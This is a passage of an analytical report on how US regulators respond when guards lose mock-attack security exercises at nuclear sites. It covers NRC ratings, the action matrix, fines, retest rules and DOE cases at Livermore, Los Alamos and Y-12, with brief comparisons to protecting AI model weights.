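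The scoring method rates the scenario rather than the guards. As King described it, the score measures how many of the design basis threat's capabilities a scenario uses, and a maximum score keeps scenarios from becoming too complex. Results from the new exercises may therefore differ from earlier ones because the attacks are simpler. The yearly results will become even harder to interpret once plants run the exercises themselves and the NRC only observes. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that this change would be complete by 2028.

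Ending the automatic Green could also lead to more serious findings for some losses, an effect its supporters did not emphasise. The staff's proposal would still let inspectors assess other deficiencies found during an exercise. If they traced a loss to a flaw such as the contractors' fence, they might rate that flaw under the baseline process, where it could be White or Yellow. Other losses would lead to no finding. Much depends on whether inspectors treat the cause of a loss as a separate deficiency, which is unclear from the NRC's public documents.

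## From a finding to fines, orders and shutdown

The NRC responds to violations at a power plant in two ways. It gives most of them a colour, and the colours determine how closely it oversees the plant. It handles the rest through traditional enforcement, which covers violations that were wilful, had actual consequences or impeded its work. These are the violations most likely to lead to a fine. A Green finding for a failed exercise brings neither closer oversight nor a fine, provided the licensee corrects the problem.

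### The action matrix

The NRC decides how to respond to a plant's record using a table called the action matrix. The matrix combines inspection findings with performance indicators, figures that licensees report every quarter, such as how often their intrusion alarms were available. Security has counted in the matrix alongside reactor safety since 2012, so problems with guards and pumps can add up. The current version is in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), or Inspection Manual Chapter 0305, revised on 14 May.

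| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green inputs, or White findings that the licensee identified itself | Routine inspections |
| 2 | Any other White input | Inspects the licensee's analysis of the cause; a branch chief or division director meets the licensee |
| 3 | One Yellow input | Inspects more broadly and checks independently how far the problem extends; the regional administrator meets senior managers |
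| 4 | Two or more Yellow inputs, or one Red | Inspects in depth and records the licensee's commitments in a letter; the commissioners normally meet the licensee within six months; orders are possible |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | Orders the plant to shut down |

The May revision changed the criteria for entering Columns 2, 3 and 4, according to the NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026). Under the new criteria, a plant stays in Column 2 no matter how many White findings it has. The tables inspectors use to rate physical security weaknesses have no Red rating, so a single weakness rated with them can move a plant no further than Column 3. A second Yellow finding, for either security or reactor safety, would move it to Column 4.

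No column includes a fine. In Columns 2 and 3 the only regulatory action is more inspection, which takes the licensee's time and money but isn't a penalty.

When a security problem moves a plant into Column 2, the NRC notifies the state governor. From Column 3 onward, it also notifies Congress and the Department of Homeland Security. The public learns only that the plant has a security input above Green, but the columns are public, so a reader can sometimes work out the colour. For example, if a plant is in Column 3 and has no safety problem above White, its security input must be Yellow. A plant that is in Column 3 or beyond solely because of security doesn't need to hold the formal public meeting that the NRC otherwise requires.

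A finding counts from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors presented it at their closing meeting with the licensee, even if the NRC decides its colour months later. If inspectors present a possible White finding in mid-August and the NRC confirms it in November, the plant is treated as having been in Column 2 since 1 July, before the inspectors arrived. It stays there until it passes the extra inspection. A plant in Column 4 must also carry out the commitments in its letter, and the NRC may keep some of the additional oversight in place for up to two years afterwards.

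Davies (2026) reported for the news agency NucNet, in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*, that the latest annual assessment, for 2025, put 90 reactors in Column 1, the top category, five in the second and none in the lowest three. Safety problems probably explain why the five were in the second column, since security inspections at power plants that year produced no finding above Green, but an older security finding could still have been open.

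### When the NRC can order a shutdown

A plant in Column 4 may keep running. The NRC must consider stronger measures, including a shutdown order, but it doesn't have to use them. Its staff can inspect in phases, so managers learn whether continued operation is acceptable before the licensee finishes analysing the causes.

The NRC must order a plant in Column 5 to shut down. It places a plant there when it no longer has reasonable assurance that the licensee "can or will" operate in a way that protects the public. Examples include multiple escalated violations, a loss of confidence that the plant still matches its approved design, and a pattern of managers failing to prevent significant problems from recurring. The agency expects a plant to have passed through Column 4 first, but doesn't require it. After a shutdown order, the commissioners meet the company's senior managers to discuss what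 must happen before the plant can run again.

The NRC can also act without using the matrix. Under its August 2025 Enforcement Policy (NRC, 2025), it may demand immediate action, up to a shutdown, if a violation is so serious that the public no longer has adequate protection, or if the licensee's controls have failed so seriously that the NRC doubts the company can provide that protection. The NRC has since revised the policy, but the summary published with the February revision (NRC, 2026) lists no change to this power.

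The same policy allows a plant to keep operating despite a violation if the risk is acceptable. After a lost exercise, the NRC's choice between these two powers probably depends on the plant's temporary protections. If the licensee has posted a capable officer at the right door by midnight, the NRC can reasonably conclude that the plant is protected. The NRC would have a much stronger case for an order if the licensee refused to post anyone, because the route the mock attackers had just used would still be open.

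A milder option is a deviation from the matrix. In rare cases, the NRC's executive director for operations can approve a stronger or weaker response than the plant's column calls for, without changing the column. The NRC's example is a type of finding that its rating process did not anticipate and that therefore gets too much or too little attention. NRC managers could hardly argue that a badly lost exercise was unanticipated, because the agency deliberately chose Green for every ineffective exercise.

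### Severity levels, fines and orders

Colours are a poor measure of dishonesty. If a supervisor signs for training that never took place, the missing training may have done little to weaken the plant's defences, but inspectors can no longer trust its records. Traditional enforcement deals with this kind of case, along with violations that had actual consequences. The NRC gives each violation one of four severity levels:

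- Level I, if it caused or could have caused serious safety or security consequences
- Level II, if those consequences were or could have been significant
- Level III, if they were or could have been moderate
- Level IV, if it was more than minor but had little or no potential consequence

Violations above Level IV lead to what the NRC calls escalated enforcement.

The main sanctions are a notice of violation (a formal citation), a civil penalty (a fine), and an order to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), the NRC generally treats Level IV violations as "noncited", meaning it records them without issuing a notice. It can also bar individuals from the industry, for a fixed period or permanently. The Department of Justice may prosecute some violations as crimes.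 The NRC can issue an order because of a security concern even if the licensee has broken no rule, as it did across the industry after September 2001.

The maximum fine is $372,240 per violation, per day, so a violation that lasted 30 days could in theory cost a licensee about $11.2 million, though the NRC can set a lower amount. The maximum would normally have risen with inflation in 2026, but the NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) explains that a government shutdown kept statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation.

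Some licensees negotiate a settlement through the NRC's alternative dispute resolution programme. The NRC then writes the agreed corrective actions into a confirmatory order, and its regional office must check that the licensee carries them out. In its *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026), the NRC clarified in July that it wants these settlements to include more comprehensive corrections than it would expect from traditional enforcement. A licensee that settles might therefore avoid part of a fine but have to make more extensive corrections.

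The NRC can give a single event both a colour and a severity level. For the falsified training record, it would rate the missing training by colour and enter the result in the action matrix. It would separately assign the falsification a severity level. That level would not by itself move the plant to another column, but the NRC would consider it when choosing among the responses available within the plant's column. Repeated escalated violations could help put a plant in Column 5.

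The NRC may send inspectors back after one violation at Level I or II, or after two at Level III within 12 months. Three less serious violations, at Level IV, may also be enough if they occur within a year and all fall into the same category, such as wilfulness. The inspectors check that the licensee understands the causes and has considered how the violations affected its safety culture.

The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024 across everything it regulates, by Morgan Lewis's count. These include actions against individuals and companies without licences. Security inspections at power plants found only two violations more severe than Level IV in 2025.

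### How a licensee contests a rating

A licensee's best chance to change a finding's colour is before the NRC makes it final. Under changes that took effect in May 2026, NRC staff may offer the licensee a "choice call" before they issue a preliminary rating. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes two options: the licensee can receive the preliminary rating and respond in writing or at a meeting called a regulatory conference, or it can go straight to the final rating.

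A licensee can receive its final security rating sooner if it declines to present more information at a conference or in writing, but the NRC will then not hear an appeal against that rating.

Appeals go to the regional administrator or the director of the responsible office, and they do not suspend the rating. The finding still counts in the action matrix until the NRC tells the licensee in writing that it has changed the result, so a plant may have the extra inspection during its appeal. Disputing the violation itself is a separate matter, and the July changes to the Enforcement Manual added guidance on keeping the NRC's effort in proportion to the dispute.

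None of this helps much with a lost exercise, because green is already the least serious colour. The licensee has more to gain from arguing that the controllers' mistakes made the exercise indeterminate, or that its own performance was not deficient.

### Where a lost exercise stops

Under the process in force at the start of 2026, the NRC would rate the loss at the invented plant as a Green finding. If the plant had no other problems, it would stay in Column 1. The licensee would correct the weakness through its corrective action programme, and the NRC would continue its routine inspections. Nobody would notify the governor, and no senior official would need to meet the company. If the NRC has since stopped treating the loss as a finding, it would not enter the matrix at all.

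The plant would stay in Column 1 however many exercises it lost, as long as every finding was Green and the licensee corrected each one.

The NRC does look for patterns among findings of any colour, but the thresholds are high. It identifies a theme when a site has at least 20 findings in a year that involve human performance, or 12 that involve failures to identify and resolve problems. If the same theme appears in three assessment letters in a row, the NRC opens a formal issue and can later ask for an assessment of the site's safety culture. US nuclear power plants together had 61 security findings in 2025, so a site is unlikely to reach either threshold through security findings alone.

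### What would take the case further

The simplest way for the invented plant to come under closer oversight would be a finding about the contractors' fence that blocked the guard. If inspectors treated the fence as a separate deficiency and rated it White, the plant would move to Column 2, and inspectors would return to examine why nobody had consulted the security department.

That might not happen if the licensee gets credit for finding the fence. Since May, a plant with a White finding has stayed in Column 1 if the licensee identified the problem itself, and the NRC reviews the licensee's analysis during a routine inspection. This rewards companies for looking for their own weaknesses, but it's unclear how the NRC would apply it to an exercise. The licensee's staff found the fence when they retraced the guard's route, but they retraced it only because the mock attackers had won. The NRC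 does not count "self-revealing" findings, which come to light through an event, as licensee-identified, and a lost exercise could plausibly be such an event.

The question will matter more when plants run the exercises themselves, because the NRC wants those exercises to help licensees find their own deficiencies. If the NRC gives licensees credit for whatever they find, a plant could lose its own exercise, discover a White weakness as a result, and remain in Column 1.

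Failing to correct the weakness is more serious. If the licensee removes the extra officer after a week and leaves the fence where it is, it breaks the rule requiring it to correct security failures, and the exposure continues. If inspectors find the fence still blocking the guard's route six months later, the finding would be White under the baseline tables. After more than a year it would be Yellow, which would put the plant in Column 3. If managers knew about the danger and deliberately left it, the NRC could also treat the violation as wilful and consider a fine.

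Giving inspectors false information could lead to a fine even if the security weakness was minor. Suppose the security manager tells inspectors that an officer stood at the pump room door every night, but the duty roster shows that the post was empty on Sunday. The missed shift might rate Green, but deliberately misleading the inspectors would be a separate violation. The NRC would give that violation a severity level because inspectors rely on what licensees tell them.

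### Escalated cases in the public record

The NRC's public figures for 2018 to 2025 show no fine or shutdown resulting from a lost exercise. The agency rated all eight losses Green, so the losses alone would not have led to either.

The figures do not rule out an escalated case connected with an exercise. The NRC found two violations above Level IV at power plants in 2025, but its public report withholds what the licensees did, whether they were fined and which inspections uncovered the violations. The two could be among that year's five findings from force-on-force inspections. An exercise might, for example, bring to light a false statement about guard training that had nothing to do with who won.

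The record before 2018 is less clear, because a failed exercise could probably be rated above Green then. The May 2026 version of Chapter 0305 still includes instructions for closing findings above Green that involve force-on-force exercises. These instructions may date from when the NRC gave such ratings, or they may cover separate deficiencies that inspectors find during an exercise. They don't establish that any plant paid a fine or shut down.

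The NRC gave the backup power failure a higher colour, Yellow, but the failure had nothing to do with an exercise. Under the current matrix, a Yellow would put a plant in Column 3. Under the new rating method, the same weakness would be White, and the plant would go no further than Column 2.

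## Correcting the weakness and testing again

The licensee must repair the weakness behind a lost exercise, whatever colour the exercise receives. From 1 January 2026, the NRC's rules also required a new mock attack at any plant that had lost an exercise. That requirement may have lasted only six months, because the NRC changed its inspection programme again on 1 July.

### The retest rules of January 2026

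After an ineffective exercise, the NRC had to review the licensee's corrective actions and run one new exercise itself. The review can show inspectors whether the licensee identified the right cause and changed its plans, training or equipment to remove it, but only an exercise gives evidence about whether the guards can now defeat the mock attackers.

At the hypothetical plant, a fence built by contractors delayed a guard, who arrived too late to save the diesel pump. Inspectors would check whether contractors now need the security department's approval before building across a guard's route, and whether every shift has practised the revised response. Then the mock attackers would return. The rules do not specify whether they must attack the pump again. If they chose a different target, the guards could win without anyone learning whether the correction worked.

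An indeterminate exercise, one that nobody could reliably judge, led to one of three responses, depending mainly on how much the inspectors had learned before the exercise went wrong.

| Usable observations | What went wrong | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody could determine the outcome | The NRC runs a new exercise |
| Some | Several problems with the guards' performance, or significant problems with the controllers | The NRC observes an exercise run by the licensee |
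| Some | Isolated problems with guards or controllers | The NRC reviews the corrective actions |

A new NRC exercise was required only when the first had produced no usable information. In other cases, the inspection team and NRC managers decided whether to hold one, using the table's descriptions as examples.

Observing a licensee's exercise is a weaker check than running one. According to the NRC's background paper, licensees' exercises lack the safeguards against conflicts of interest that the agency uses in its own, such as independent attackers and standardised laser equipment. An observed exercise may still be enough if the first exercise ended in confusion because of poor refereeing and the inspectors had already seen most of the defence at work.

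Return visits became more likely in January, when the NRC cut each inspection from two exercises to one. With two, inspectors could often finish on the same trip even if bad weather or a refereeing failure spoiled one. King estimated that an inspection with two exercises would take 144 to 208 inspector-hours under the new format, and about 32 fewer with one. A second exercise therefore takes about 32 inspector-hours if the inspectors are already on site, while a separate trip for one exercise could take 112 to 176, but the commissioners kept the single exercise.

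A second exercise in the same week was a poor retest, though, because the licensee would have had only a day or two to fix whatever went wrong in the first. That is enough time to post an extra guard but not to retrain every shift.

### When the retest also fails

If the guards lost again, the January rules directed inspectors to consider whether the repair had been ineffective or even helped cause the new loss, or whether the loss came from a new problem unrelated to the repair.

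Suppose the invented plant has installed its barrier and given the guard a clear path to the diesel pump. In the retest she arrives on time, but the attackers take cover behind the barrier and she cannot hit them, so the repair has contributed to the loss. If instead the night shift is on duty and nobody has shown its guards the new path, the repair has no practical effect. In both cases inspectors have reason to doubt the licensee's other repairs, since the same people probably planned and checked them.

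The attackers might also ignore the diesel pump and disable the plant by a route that nobody had tested before. In that case, the original repair may be sound, and the plant has another weakness that a single exercise against a single target set could easily have missed. The plant needs temporary protections just as urgently, but more work on the fence would not fix the new problem.

The answers could affect the next round of follow-up. The NRC could run another exercise, observe one run by the licensee, or review how the licensee had corrected wider problems in its security programme. The answers could do little to change the rating. The NRC listed these questions among the factors that inspectors may review before settling a finding's final significance, but the automatic Green has no exception for a retest.

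The rules set no limit on the number of retests and no tougher response to a second or third loss.

### How soon retests happen and whether plants fail them

The January rules set no deadline for a retest, and the NRC's public reports give no dates for any it has held. An ordinary inspection spans four weeks, with two weeks on site separated by a two-week gap that will grow to three weeks in 2027. If the NRC plans a retest in the same way, it can hardly finish one within a month of the loss, and finding a time when inspectors and attackers are available would probably take longer.

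The public record includes one postponed inspection, at the River Bend plant in Louisiana. The NRC could not complete it in 2025 because of the lapse in government funding and an unplanned outage at the site. It finished the inspection, including the exercise, in the first quarter of 2026. This suggests that the agency can fit an extra exercise into its schedule within a few months, although this one was not a retest.

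No public NRC report identifies a plant that failed an exercise and then failed the retest, but this is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the reports do not identify retests at all. The 2025 exercise total covers only the two exercises planned for each regular inspection, so either there were no separate retests that year or the NRC left them out.

The totals for 2023 are also uninformative. The NRC recorded 33 effective exercises, one ineffective and one indeterminate. Under the rules of January 2026, both the ineffective and the indeterminate exercise would have led to some follow-up, but those rules did not yet exist, and the rules in force at the time were not public. There were no ineffective exercises in 2024, so the plant that failed in 2023 did not fail again that year if the NRC retested it and included the result in its count.

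Plants that won earlier exercises have still lost later ones. The NRC's inspectors still find ineffective exercises at plants that have been through several previous inspections. The seventh three-year cycle ended in 2025, so a plant that lost that year would normally have been through six earlier rounds. A plant can lose after winning because guards leave, contractors put up fences, and the attackers try something new.

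### How much one pass proves

An unrepaired plant can pass an exercise through luck or because the attackers choose another route, and a repaired plant can still fail through bad luck. A pass is better evidence that the weakness has been fixed when repaired plants would pass much more often than unrepaired ones.

The following figures are illustrative, since the NRC publishes nothing from which to estimate the real ones. Suppose a repaired site wins 95% of exercises and an unrepaired one wins 60%. Before the retest, the inspectors think the repair is equally likely to have worked or failed. Among 200 such sites, 100 of each kind, 95 repaired sites and 60 unrepaired ones would win a retest. About 61% of the 155 winners would be repaired, so a pass raises the inspectors' confidence that the repair worked from 50% to 61%. That is a small gain for a full-scale mock battle.

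Further wins raise confidence in the repair only slowly. If the exercises are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in the next, each win multiplies the odds that the site is repaired by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. The last column of the table shows what happens if the attackers aim at the old weakness, so that an unrepaired site wins only 20% of the time.

| Exercises won in a row | Chance the site is repaired, if an unrepaired site wins 60% | Chance the site is repaired, if an unrepaired site wins 20% |
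|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 61% | 83% |
| Two | 71% | 96% |
| Five | 91% | More than 99.9% |

On these assumptions, one exercise aimed at the old weakness gives better evidence of whether it was repaired than two general ones. But the guards may guess which attack is coming. If an unrepaired site can rehearse for it, the site is more likely to pass, and a pass is weaker evidence of a repair. An exercise aimed at the diesel pump also gives little information about the rest of the plant.

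A loss is far more informative than a win. With the original figures, five of the 100 repaired sites and 40 of the 100 unrepaired ones would lose the retest. Only five of those 45 sites are repaired, so a single loss cuts the chance that the repair worked from 50% to 11%.

The review of corrective actions matters because it changes how confident inspectors are before the exercise. If they have examined the repair and are 80% confident in it, one pass in a general exercise raises that to about 86%. Starting from 50%, they would need four passes to reach the same level. The January rules therefore sensibly required both the review and the exercise.

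Waiting for several passes is impractical at the normal pace of one exercise every three years. Five exercises would span twelve years, and the plant's guards, barriers and strategy might have changed by then. Holding the exercises close together would be faster, but the results might not be independent. If the same well-drilled shift defended the plant each time, five passes would show mainly that this shift was good.

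### Whether a lost exercise still leads to a retest

Since July 2026 the NRC has inspected force-on-force exercises under Inspection Procedure 71130.17. The procedure is not public, but the public documents suggest that it probably does not require a retest after a loss.

King proposed that licensees handle weaknesses found in an exercise through their own corrective action programmes, with NRC inspectors reviewing the corrections during routine inspections. The commissioners approved the proposal in April. King's paper does not expressly abolish the return exercise, and the commissioners' decision, as Safford recorded it, does not mention retests. The NRC's public summary of the new procedure gives a frequency of once every three calendar years, with no provision for returning sooner.

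The January retest rule is part of the force-on-force rating process, which the NRC's manual still listed at the end of August, so an exercise labeled "ineffective" still formally requires a new one. But the commissioners have approved dropping that label, and if inspectors stop using it, no exercise would trigger the rule.

Retests are more likely to be kept for exercises that nobody could judge. An exercise that yields no usable information may not satisfy the three-yearly evaluation that section 170D requires. King gave this as the reason a spoiled single exercise would make another inspection necessary. When the guards lose, the NRC has completed its evaluation, and the law does not require a second exercise. Oddly, a plant whose exercise ended in confusion may therefore be more certain to be tested again than one whose guards clearly lost.

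The NRC can still choose to retest a plant. According to its *Security Inspection Program for Operating Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2026), inspectors and their managers must evaluate problems to decide whether follow-up inspections are necessary, and the agency can design a special inspection for an issue that its existing procedures do not cover. The commissioners also told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if licensees' performance declined significantly. Managers could use any of these grounds to justify a retest after a badly lost exercise.

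### Routine checks on the repair

Without a retest, the main check on a repair is the inspection of the licensee's corrective action programme. The programme covers the whole plant, from pumps to radiation protection, and inspectors review only a sample of the problems recorded in it. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), which took effect on 1 September, calls for an in-depth review of seven to nine issues per site each year. The budget is 90 to 110 hours, or about 12 or 13 hours per issue.

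Those issues should represent all seven areas of the NRC's oversight, including security, so an even spread would include about one security problem a year. That problem might not involve physical security, since cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. However, inspectors consider risk when choosing issues, so a failed exercise should get their attention.

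Dropping the Green finding makes the loss somewhat easier to overlook. The NRC expects inspectors to examine the licensee's response to a sample of findings and violations in each area. A loss that is no longer a finding falls outside that group, although inspectors can still select it from other sources, such as problems the licensee identified. They may also review the issue while some corrective actions are still only planned. At the invented plant, they could approve a new rule for contractors before any guard had run the revised route.

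A second opportunity comes every three years, when a team, usually of two people, spends 64 to 81 hours on the site's whole corrective action programme. Security specialists may join the team, but the NRC does not require it.

Other security inspections could catch a repair that has lapsed. Four kinds remain under the NRC's *Security* (2026): cybersecurity, daily security operations, security performance and force-on-force. Inspectors stationed at each plant inspect daily operations, for which the NRC's *Security Operations* (2026) allows 16 to 24 hours a year. They might notice that contractors had put up another fence. Regional inspectors examine security performance every year and can include the licensee's own drills and exercises in their sample. These inspectors would find out whether the guards could now stop the attack that had beaten them only if they happened to watch an exercise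 that included it.

The best substitute for a retest may be an exercise already on the schedule. The commissioners kept the NRC's separate inspection of a licensee-run exercise, though they want the staff to use fewer inspectors and more technology. That exercise would test the repair if it came after the loss and its scenario used the same route, but the public documents don't require either condition.

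Plants that lose an exercise between 2026 and 2028 will run their next scheduled test themselves while the NRC observes. Unless the NRC decides to return sooner, these plants may never have to defeat an NRC-run attack to show that they have fixed the problem.

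## Failed tests at sites that guard material from theft

Attackers in a reactor exercise win by destroying equipment. At sites that hold weapons-grade material, guards must also prevent theft, which is closer to the problem of protecting model weights. The US government has moved material away from poorly defended sites, consolidated it at fewer sites, and halted work after a security failure. The NRC does not normally do any of these things after a failed reactor exercise.

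### The two fuel plants

The NRC licenses two factories that process highly enriched uranium: BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee. Their design basis threat includes sabotage, theft, and diversion, which means someone with legitimate access quietly taking material. A thief has to reach the uranium and then escape with it, so guards who fail to stop the thief on the way in may still do so on the way out.

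The NRC oversees these plants separately from reactors, as King explained to the commissioners, so the colour ratings, including the automatic Green, do not apply to them. Inspectors instead give each violation a severity level. If mock thieves won because of a violation that could have let real thieves take weapons-grade uranium, the NRC could reasonably rate the violation as more serious than Level IV and consider a fine.

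The NRC has probably not had to make that choice recently. The eight exercises lost from 2018 to 2025 all led to Green findings, which fuel plants cannot receive, so the losses happened at reactors. Unless the count leaves out fuel plants, they lost none. The two fuel plants, each holding two exercises every three years, would have held only about ten in that time. Guards who lose one exercise in five, on average, would still have an 11% chance of winning ten in a row.

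In 2025 the NRC inspected the fuel plants six times and found three Level IV violations, all involving access control. King said the staff would consider extending the 2026 changes to reactor exercises to the fuel plants, in coordination with the plants and Naval Reactors, the government office responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion.

### The 2008 exercise at Livermore

The public record is much fuller for the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the country's nuclear weapons sites and hires companies to run them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE, oversees the companies' work. Because the government owns the sites and the material, it can move the material or replace the company without revoking a licence.

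Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in the San Francisco Bay area, kept plutonium and highly enriched uranium in a facility called the Superblock. DOE inspectors staged a mock attack there in April 2008. The attackers defeated the guards and reached the simulated nuclear material, according to *Livermore Mock Terrorists Exercise Ends in Debacle* (2008) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that had long argued for removing the plutonium and uranium.

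The most detailed public account of what went wrong is *Nuclear Security* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The guards did well in individual qualification tests but fought poorly as a team. They communicated badly and did not go to the fighting positions in their plan, and their commanders could not direct them effectively. The strategy also relied on an armoured vehicle with a multi-barrelled machine gun, which had numerous technical problems. Safety and security concerns had kept officers from testing the gun at the Superblock, and environmental concerns from training with it at the nearby range.

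The laboratory had reported completing every required test of this vehicle. Those tests measured how quickly officers could reach and position the gun, but not how well it would work in an attack. The laboratory had also skipped its annual force-on-force exercise in 2007. NNSA's office at the site still rated every area of security satisfactory that September.

The people running the 2008 exercise made mistakes too, such as failing to tell participants about simulated explosions. GAO noted that these errors might have affected the outcome. The NRC might have called such an exercise at a reactor indeterminate. The DOE inspectors had other evidence, including smaller tests of the guards' skills, and gave the guard force the lowest possible rating.

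### Corrections and retests

By 9 May NNSA had sent security experts to the laboratory and begun upgrades, according to NNSA's *Security Inspection of Livermore Lab Completed* (2008). The laboratory later wrote corrective action plans for 54 deficiencies. By December it reported completing 136 of the 185 steps planned for the four weakest areas of security. The extra training increased guards' overtime by 30% and contributed to a $5.5 million budget shortfall, which NNSA covered.

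The laboratory held two full-scale exercises in August 2008 and two more in November, and GAO reported that the guards performed successfully in all four. DOE's independent inspectors planned to return in April 2009 to run their own exercise. The laboratory's *U.S. Department of Energy review shows strengthened security posture at Lawrence Livermore* describes what appears to be that visit, in which the guards "quickly repelled" the attackers.

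Winning five exercises in a year is much better evidence that the laboratory fixed the problem than passing the single retest in the NRC's January 2026 rules would be. The laboratory ran four of the five exercises itself, although NNSA security officials watched the August and November exercises.

Security weaknesses can return after they appear to have been fixed. In 2002 inspectors found weaknesses in the guards' training and command. The guards performed well in a 2006 exercise, but the same weaknesses had returned by 2008. Inspectors also found the laboratory's method of assessing its own vulnerabilities deficient in 1999, called it a model for other sites in 2000 and found it deficient again in 2008.

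The failure also cost the company running the laboratory money. For the 2008 fiscal year, NNSA paid it $1.3 million for safe and secure operations, which was 9% of the incentive fee available in that area and about $13 million less than the maximum. NNSA's reasons included the inspection results and other significant security problems, so the failed exercise explains only part of the reduction.

### Why the material left Livermore

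NNSA later removed the laboratory's most sensitive material, but it had decided to do so before the exercise.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2006 | NNSA announces the first shipment and plans to remove nearly all the material by 2014 |
| October 2007 | NNSA decides to remove all Category I material, the type and quantity that needs the most protection |
| December 2007 | NNSA brings the deadline forward to 2012 |
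| March 2008 | DOE agrees to the removal and to suspending planned security upgrades |
| April 2008 | The guards lose the exercise |
| September 2012 | NNSA announces that the removal is complete |

The early dates come from two announcements NNSA made at the time, *Special Nuclear Materials Being Drawn Down at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2006) and *Consolidation of Nuclear Weapons Material Continues* (2008), so nobody could have revised the dates after the failed exercise. This is strong evidence that the exercise did not cause the removal.

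The exercise didn't bring the deadline forward either. GAO agreed with officials that they had no feasible way to finish much sooner. The processing equipment already ran around the clock, and each package of plutonium oxide took about two months to prepare. Other sites had no room for unpackaged material. The laboratory had about 1,700 items to process and package (Riley, 2013, *Overview of the De-Inventory Effort at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*).

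The main motive was probably to save money. Plaue (2012), the site representative of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, wrote in *LLNL Activity Report for Week Ending September 21, 2012* that NNSA primarily wanted to reduce security costs by consolidating material elsewhere. The board is a federal body that oversees safety at DOE's nuclear sites.

Doubts about whether the laboratory could be defended also mattered. Houses had spread close to the fence, and Defense Daily reported that the neighbourhoods could hide approaching attackers. A month before the exercise, POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2008) revealed that NNSA had excused the laboratory from the current security requirements. The guards lost even though this exemption meant they had to meet only DOE's 2003 design basis threat, which was less demanding than the 2005 version that applied at most other sites.

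The plan to remove the material may have contributed to the loss. Officials told GAO that the decision had hurt morale, and the laboratory's security managers said that highly experienced employees had left because of it. In December 2008 the laboratory agreed to pay guards bonuses of up to $50,000 over three years if they stayed until the material was gone.

### Removal from Los Alamos

A failed test is more likely to have contributed to the removal of material from Technical Area 18, a site for nuclear experiments at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The site lay at the bottom of a canyon, which made it hard to defend. In a 1997 exercise, Army special forces hid snipers in the hills and "killed" the first guards to arrive, who were the commanders, and then the rest as they came down a narrow road in small groups. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, an advocacy group, quotes this account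 from the *Wall Street Journal*, which also reported that dozens of computer simulations had predicted that the guards would win. Military.com's *Nuke Material Stays at Los Alamos Hot Spot* (2004) reports that the attackers left with a wheelbarrow load of nuclear material.

In 2000, NNSA began looking for ways to end the work there, and in 2002 it announced that the work would move to Nevada. The most sensitive material was gone by November 2005, eight years after the test. According to Military.com's article, the Energy Secretary agreed to move the material because of years of warnings from POGO and other watchdog groups. The test gave these groups a vivid example, so it probably helped. But the long delay and NNSA's wider plan to consolidate material make it hard to say how much.

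Moving material improves security only if the new site is better defended than the old one. On 12 August 2004, guards at the Nevada building chosen for the material failed to stop a mock attack, as The Record-Courier's *Mock attack at Nevada Test Site exposes deficiencies* reported. NNSA changed procedures, added guards and expanded their training. It completed the first shipment from Los Alamos on 30 September, seven weeks after the failure.

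### Consolidation and its limits

The evidence that failed tests caused NNSA's wider programme to consolidate nuclear material is weak. NNSA had a good reason to consolidate even without failed tests, because a site that gives up its Category I material needs much less protection. NNSA's budget for physical security rose from about $360 million in 2001 to $728 million in 2008, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014). Sandia National Laboratories gave up its most sensitive material in early 2008. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Most sensitive nuclear material removed from Sandia* (2008) describes this as the first phase of a plan to consolidate material at five sites by 2012.

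By 2014 four of NNSA's seven sites held Category I material. One of them, the Nevada site, had joined the group only in 2004, when it began taking material and work from elsewhere. Consolidation makes a failure at one of the remaining sites more serious, but once the material has been shipped out, thieves have nothing to take from the old building. Moving model weights has the same benefit only if the developer also deletes the original copy.

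Some of the work can continue after the material leaves. Livermore kept small quantities for research and arranged for its staff to do the rest of their work at Los Alamos, in Nevada and in Idaho. These arrangements took years to set up, so removing material is a poor emergency response to a failed test.

### The break-in at Y-12

Some of Livermore's material went to the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which stores and processes highly enriched uranium. On 28 July 2012 three protesters cut through three fences there and hammered on the outer wall of the uranium storage building, but they did not get inside.

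*Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2012) describes a poor response by the guards. A camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside, and others heard the hammering but assumed it came from maintenance workers. The first officer to reach the protesters did not notice them until they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

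Two months earlier, a DOE assessment had indicated that the site was very likely to detect intruders, but it covered only the alarm system. Between 2010 and early 2012, DOE had also cut back its comprehensive security inspections, which usually included force-on-force exercises. A full exercise might have shown how the guards would respond.

When cameras were broken, the site sent officers to check alarms. Federal officials believed they could not demand repairs while such temporary protections, called compensatory measures, were in place. One official told the inspector general's staff that these measures could become permanent. The inspector general concluded that they were not an adequate substitute for critical equipment.

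### Halting work and replacing contractors

According to GAO, the break-in led to a two-week halt in operations at Y-12. The evidence that it caused the halt is strong, since NNSA acted immediately and GAO directly links the two. GAO also found that security incidents contributed to temporary halts at Los Alamos and Livermore in 2004 and 2005, but it does not present them as the only cause. It mentions no halt in its account of the failed 2008 exercise at Livermore. These cases show that the government will stop work after real security incidents, but not that it will do so after a failed exercise.

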